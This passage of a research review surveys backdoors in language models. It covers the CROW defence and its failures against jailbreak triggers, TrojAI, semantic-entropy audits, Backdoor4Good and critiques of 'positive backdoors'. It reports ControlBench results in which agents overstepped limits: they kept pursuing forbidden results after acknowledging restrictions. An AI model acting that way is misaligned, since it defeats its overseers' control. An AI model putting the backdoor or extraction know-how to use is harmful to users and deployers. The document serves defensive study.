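Disturbing the inputs makes CROW more effective. On Llama-2-7B, BadNets had an attack success rate (ASR) of 19.63% for targeted refusal with full CROW, compared with 48.97% with the consistency loss alone, without disturbed inputs. When the team required consistency only between the clean and disturbed embeddings, and not between layers, the ASR was 98.00%.

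CROW also worked in a small test of triggers based on meaning. The attacker wanted the model to produce negative text about Joe Biden, and his name was the trigger. CROW reduced the ASR of two such attacks from 38.09% to 0.58% and from 89.10% to 3.52%. These results are encouraging for the topic problem, though a named person is much easier to recognise than an idea.

One drawback of CROW is that it can leave a model less helpful than plain fine-tuning does. In the sentiment-steering tests on Llama-2-7B, models fine-tuned on the same 100 examples averaged 5.27 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers another LLM grades. Models treated with CROW averaged 3.77, still higher than the undefended models' 2.51.

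Choosing α is a bigger difficulty. The team used 5.5 for sentiment steering and code, and 11 for targeted refusal, so they tuned the defence to the attacker's aim, which a real defender may not know. They also report that raising α by 1 would have cut the 19.63% to below 3%. A defender without the trigger could not discover this because they could not measure the ASR. NAD had the same weakness with β. The team names the tuning of α as a limitation, along with attackers who know about CROW and design a backdoor that disturbs the layers less. They did not test such an attacker.

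### Tests by other groups

Most of these results come from tests on Llama 2, a 2023 model. The newest relevant comparison is in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) by Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, who built on BackdoorLLM's code and used Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. They tried three jailbreaking triggers: a random string, a Shakespearean style and a sentence structure. CROW barely reduced the ASR, which fell from 83.84% to 75.76% for the string, from 92.93% to 90.91% for the style and from 77.78% to 76.77% for the structure.

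This supports Li's finding that CROW fails on jailbreaking, with a different model and two different kinds of trigger. Iwahana and colleagues also show that jailbreaking backdoors can be weakened by planting a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to refuse when that trigger appears. Backdoors with the same aim cause similar changes inside the model, so the unknown one fades too, and its ASR fell to between 1.01% and 7.07%. However, the defender has to know the attacker's aim, since planting a backdoor for insults did not reliably remove one for jailbreaking.

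Both projects score jailbreaking by searching the answers for refusal phrases. An evasive or nonsensical answer without one counts as a successful attack, so the true rate of harmful answers may be lower than these figures.

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested CROW and CleanGen against an attacker who controls the whole training process and can poison all the data. They ran over 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama-2-7B, with backdoors that slant what the model writes about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Both defences moved the answers back towards the original model's tone, CleanGen more so. But whenever a defence succeeded, it greatly reduced the model's general ability or needed a lot of computation. With some word-triggered backdoors, the model's answers after CROW were also more negative than the original model's. These results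 are less favourable to CROW than its own test with Biden as the topic, probably in part because the attacker here was much stronger.

TrojAI, a much larger programme, reached a similar view of LLMs. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched it in 2019 and paid teams to detect and remove backdoors in many kinds of model. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes complete removal of backdoors and the security of LLMs as unsolved problems. The report says defenders can reduce the threat but cannot be certain a model is clean.

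TrojAI's detection results were better than that summary suggests when the backdoor was simple and strong. Four teams' best detectors perfectly separated clean LLMs from ones whose fixed trigger phrases worked more than 95% of the time. On a set of 12 LLMs with less reliable backdoors, the detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. An attacker who accepts occasional success may therefore be harder to catch. BackdoorLLM focuses mostly on high attack success rates and does not address that case.

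Work in the programme also gave some support to CROW's starting point. Reese and colleagues describe a simple test on the hidden states of 40 backdoored LLMs that could usually detect an active backdoor, and the signal was generally present by the fourth layer. Unlike CROW, the test had to learn from examples of the trigger.

TrojAI did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, and BackdoorLLM's defence tests used a model of that size. The results are good evidence that these defences have gaps, but we can infer little from them about how often the same attacks would succeed on current frontier models.

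### Looking for a slant instead of a trigger

*Propaganda AI*, on which Min and Li had the same roles as on CROW, is about models that respond to a concept, such as an ideology or a public figure, with an unusually fixed opinion. These models have no odd trigger word to find. The paper's audit is also "black-box", meaning that it uses only a model's answers, not its weights or training data.

The auditor asks several models about the same sensitive topic in different ways and collects many answers from each. The method then groups answers that have the same meaning, which it checks by asking whether each one implies the other. The spread of meanings is the semantic entropy:

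semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is about 0.69.

The audit compares models and flags a topic when one model's answers are both very uniform and unlike those of the others. Low entropy alone is not suspicious, because any good model will consistently name Paris as the capital of France.

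Min's team first showed that fine-tuning on a small, slanted dataset can tie an opinion to a concept without a special trigger word. They then audited existing models and found unusual, model-specific patterns in several model families. These patterns don't prove that anyone planted them, because a company's content policy or an uneven mix of training data could have the same effect. The term in the paper's title, "semantic divergence", is therefore more accurate than "backdoor" for these cases. Because the audit compares models with one another, it would also miss a slant that all of them share.

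Two further projects extend the work to AI agents. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) uses an LLM agent to automate backdoor attacks, with triggers that read like natural text. *BackdoorAgent* examines backdoors in agents themselves, where a trigger can affect planning, memory and tool use as well as the final answer.

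## What does Li argue about the dangers and uses of backdoors?

The slides for *BackdoorLLM* at NeurIPS 2025, *Backdoors on LLMs* (2025), end with a list of unsolved problems. Existing defences do not work against backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, and researchers do not understand well enough how backdoors work inside an LLM. These two problems are probably connected, since a defender who doesn't know how a model stores a backdoor has to guess what to repair.

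On the homepage, Li describes a broader aim of making AI systems that are secure, robust and interpretable, and that fit human values and cognition. Li wants simple solutions grounded in theory. Li also lists the controllable and safe deployment of LLMs and agents as a research topic.

No talks or interviews by Li on AI risk or policy appear to be available in English. Li's public positions on these subjects come from co-authored papers, so they are shared by all the authors.

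### Why alignment may not be enough

Li's fullest statement on the subject is a May 2026 position paper, *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*. Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue that alignment, which means training a model to follow human preferences and safety rules, makes good behaviour likely but does not guarantee that people can stop a misbehaving agent. They want developers to treat controllability as a separate goal. Authorised people should be able to halt, override, redirect or restrict a system while it runs, and the system should work normally when nobody intervenes.

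Their evidence is ControlBench, a set of 900 tasks in which an agent's objective conflicts with an explicit restriction. An agent that combined the open-source framework OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept working towards the forbidden result in 63% of the tasks. Two kinds of add-on safety "skills" lowered that to 58% and 59%. In tasks about gathering information on internal systems, the failure rate was 93% without the skills and at least 90% with them. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to get the same result.

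The agent without safety skills had 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, while the others had ten minutes and five retries, so the skills may have helped even less than the small difference suggests.

Li and colleagues propose a control layer outside the model that checks each action before the agent can carry it out, keeps restrictions in force for the whole task and records every decision. They have not built it, so the paper makes a stronger case for better control than for this remedy. On governance, they want evidence that high-risk systems stay under human control. They acknowledge that someone must also decide who may interrupt a system, but leave that question open.

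### Triggers as controls

Two months earlier, in *Backdoor4Good*, Li and eight co-authors had proposed a control inside the model. They argue that a backdoor is a way to switch on a behaviour, and that whether it is a threat or a safety feature depends on intent and governance.

The idea has precedents. In 2018, researchers proposed using backdoors as watermarks, or hidden marks of ownership. With BackdoorAlign (2024), a company that lets customers fine-tune its model ties the model's refusals to a secret trigger, so that harmful customer data cannot easily remove them. SudoLM withholds chosen knowledge unless the user supplies a key.

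*Backdoor4Good* describes all such uses with three parts: a trigger T, an activation mechanism A that detects it, and a utility function U that defines the wanted behaviour. For an input x and an original model f:

output = U(x) if A(T, x) = 1

output = f(x) otherwise

The paper tests four uses: safety refusals, a fixed writing style, a statement of the model's identity, and access control. In the access-control example, a patient describes a medical problem. T is a marker in the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions to the model. If the model detects the marker (A), it begins with an "access granted" line and gives a medical answer (U). Without the marker, it offers general information and says it can't give personal medical advice.

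For each use, the team fine-tuned the model on 200 ordinary examples and 200 with the trigger, to lower this total:

total loss = average loss on ordinary examples + λ × average loss on triggered examples

λ sets how much the triggered examples count. This is almost the same sum that Li used in 2021 to explain why models learn backdoors, except that here the developer adds the second part on purpose.

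The formula makes the control look more exact than it is. The model learns to detect the trigger during training, with no separate program to check for it, so it can miss a trigger or show the behaviour without one.

### What the tests found

The table shows how often each model produced the wanted behaviour with the trigger and, after the slash, without it.

| Model | Safety refusals | Model identity | Style | Access control |
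|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 94% / 2% | 82% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% / 2% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 2% | 100% / 0% |
| Llama2-13B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

These results are strong for so little training, about two to four minutes per use. On Llama3.1 and Qwen, 10 to 20 triggered examples were nearly enough.

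The low rates of safety refusals without the trigger may be a problem, though. In the paper's example, the model without the trigger complies with a request for an app that helps drivers evade speed cameras. If the team tested similar requests, 0% means the model refused none of them. In *BackdoorLLM*, an unmodified Llama-2-13B refused about nine in ten harmful requests, so this training may have removed safety that the model already had. An operator who forgot the trigger would then have a less safe model than before. It would be safer to make refusal the default and require a trigger to relax it.

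The authors also say that the models kept their general abilities, but some of their tests can't show this. Every model scored 50% on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Guessing would give the same score, so it had little room to fall. The authors describe scores on this and two other language tests as nearly identical across the four uses, but Qwen's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews ranged from 72% to 86%.

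The triggers mostly kept working after further fine-tuning on general instructions, but some weakened after fine-tuning on code. Safety refusals were among the more fragile behaviours in certain models. The paper reports that failing triggers mostly faded and did not cause erratic behaviour. Fading is dangerous for a safety refusal, though, because the model starts answering harmful requests again.

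When the team put all four triggers into one model, Llama3.1 and Qwen still responded to each almost perfectly. On Gemma, access control became much less reliable, while the other three kept working. The team concludes that controls can interfere with each other and that developers need explicit rules for which one takes priority.

### Can a secret phrase control access?

The paper describes beneficial triggers as typically transparent and meaningful, unlike an attacker's. Yet it also uses secret triggers to prove ownership, hides system-prompt triggers from users and counts stealth as a merit. These claims are consistent if the owner and auditors know the triggers but users don't. Access control may need that secrecy, though a trigger that only switches the model's style does not.

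Once a secret phrase leaks, it cannot secure access by itself, because anyone who can put it into the system prompt gets the restricted answers. On a hosted service, the operator can check a user's identity before adding the trigger, so the login provides the security and the trigger only turns on the restricted answers. People who download a model write their own system prompts, so secrecy is the main protection for downloaded models. Even on hosted services, system prompts are hard to keep secret. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that coding agents could recover them from frontier models through interaction alone.

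Because training takes so few resources, an owner could quickly add a new trigger after a leak. But the owner would also have to remove the old one, and any copies of the model that other people already have would still respond to it.

Li's later position paper suggests a more basic objection, although it does not cite *Backdoor4Good*. Li and colleagues argue that methods which change the model itself only affect what it is likely to do, and that binding control also needs enforcement from outside the model. A trained trigger is one of those methods, so it could be part of a controllable system but could not guarantee that an agent stops.

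### The case against "positive backdoors"

In *Position: Retire the "Positive Backdoor" Label*, Li and Kim (2026) object to calling such methods "positive" because the word suggests a degree of safety that nobody has shown. They prefer the neutral term "secret alignment". This Li is Jianwei Li of North Carolina State University, not Yige Li. Li and Kim want researchers to presume that any protective trigger is insecure until it passes tests of six properties: effectiveness, harmlessness to ordinary performance, persistence, efficiency, robustness to attack and reliability in use.

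Li and Kim's paper came out two months after *Backdoor4Good* but does not cite it, so it is not a direct reply. It is still relevant because Li and Kim tested BackdoorAlign and SudoLM on Llama 2 models, and Yige Li and colleagues call both special cases of their own framework.

BackdoorAlign worked well against its main target, fine-tuning on harmful data, where it cut the share of test requests that drew harmful answers from 94.91% to 5.45%. The share rose to 18.86% when the customer's data also contained a competing trigger, and it was 94.55% under a jailbreak that BackdoorAlign was not designed to stop.

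SudoLM did worse. When it guarded medical knowledge, users without the key got restricted answers to only 0.27% of direct questions, but a jailbreak raised that to 45.73%, so the knowledge can leak to people without the key. In their conference slides, Li and Kim rate SudoLM the weakest of the three methods they tested.

The third method, Instructional Fingerprinting, is a watermark. Its triggers worked every time and survived further training. However, prompts that only resembled the triggers also set off the fingerprint about half the time or more. Once an attacker knew the triggers, either of two methods could erase the fingerprint completely, so an owner who reveals a trigger in public to prove ownership cannot rely on it again.

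Li and Kim attribute these differences to how much the model has to learn. For a fingerprint, it learns a fixed reply to a few phrases, whereas for SudoLM it has to learn to detect both restricted topics and the key.

Both groups regard the mechanism as neutral and want common tests, but they differ over what researchers may claim before those tests are complete. *Backdoor4Good* covers effectiveness, ordinary performance, persistence and efficiency, but it reports no tests with jailbreaks, near-miss triggers or deliberate attempts at removal. Its claim of "tamper-resistance" is too strong because it rests on tests of ordinary further training.

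The paper's best reply is to recommend the method only for services that keep the system prompt under control, and as a complement to alignment training. This answers much of the worry about leaked triggers, but not the worry about jailbreaks, which need no access to the system prompt.

### How could an auditor tell good from bad?

An auditor cannot tell a useful backdoor from a harmful one by its mechanism. *BackdoorLLM* treats a trigger that makes a model refuse requests as an attack, while *Backdoor4Good* treats it as a safety feature. The difference is which requests the model refuses and who approved the trigger, and an auditor cannot find that approval in the model's weights.

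Li and colleagues call for tools that identify the triggers in a model, compare them with the owner's declared policies and flag any others. Declared triggers should be fairly easy to check, because the auditor can try each one, but finding undeclared ones is much harder. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues point out that existing detectors do well on standard benchmarks, but it is unclear whether they can reliably find backdoors in practice. Declared backdoors could also help an attacker hide, because an alarm from a detector would no longer mean that something was wrong.

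Removal tools create a similar problem. CROW works well against refusal backdoors, so someone who ran it on a downloaded model as a precaution might also erase a beneficial backdoor. A trigger that resisted CROW would avoid this, but an attacker could use the same design. Li and co-authors want beneficial triggers to survive accidental changes but still let owners remove them deliberately, and they do not yet have a method that does both.
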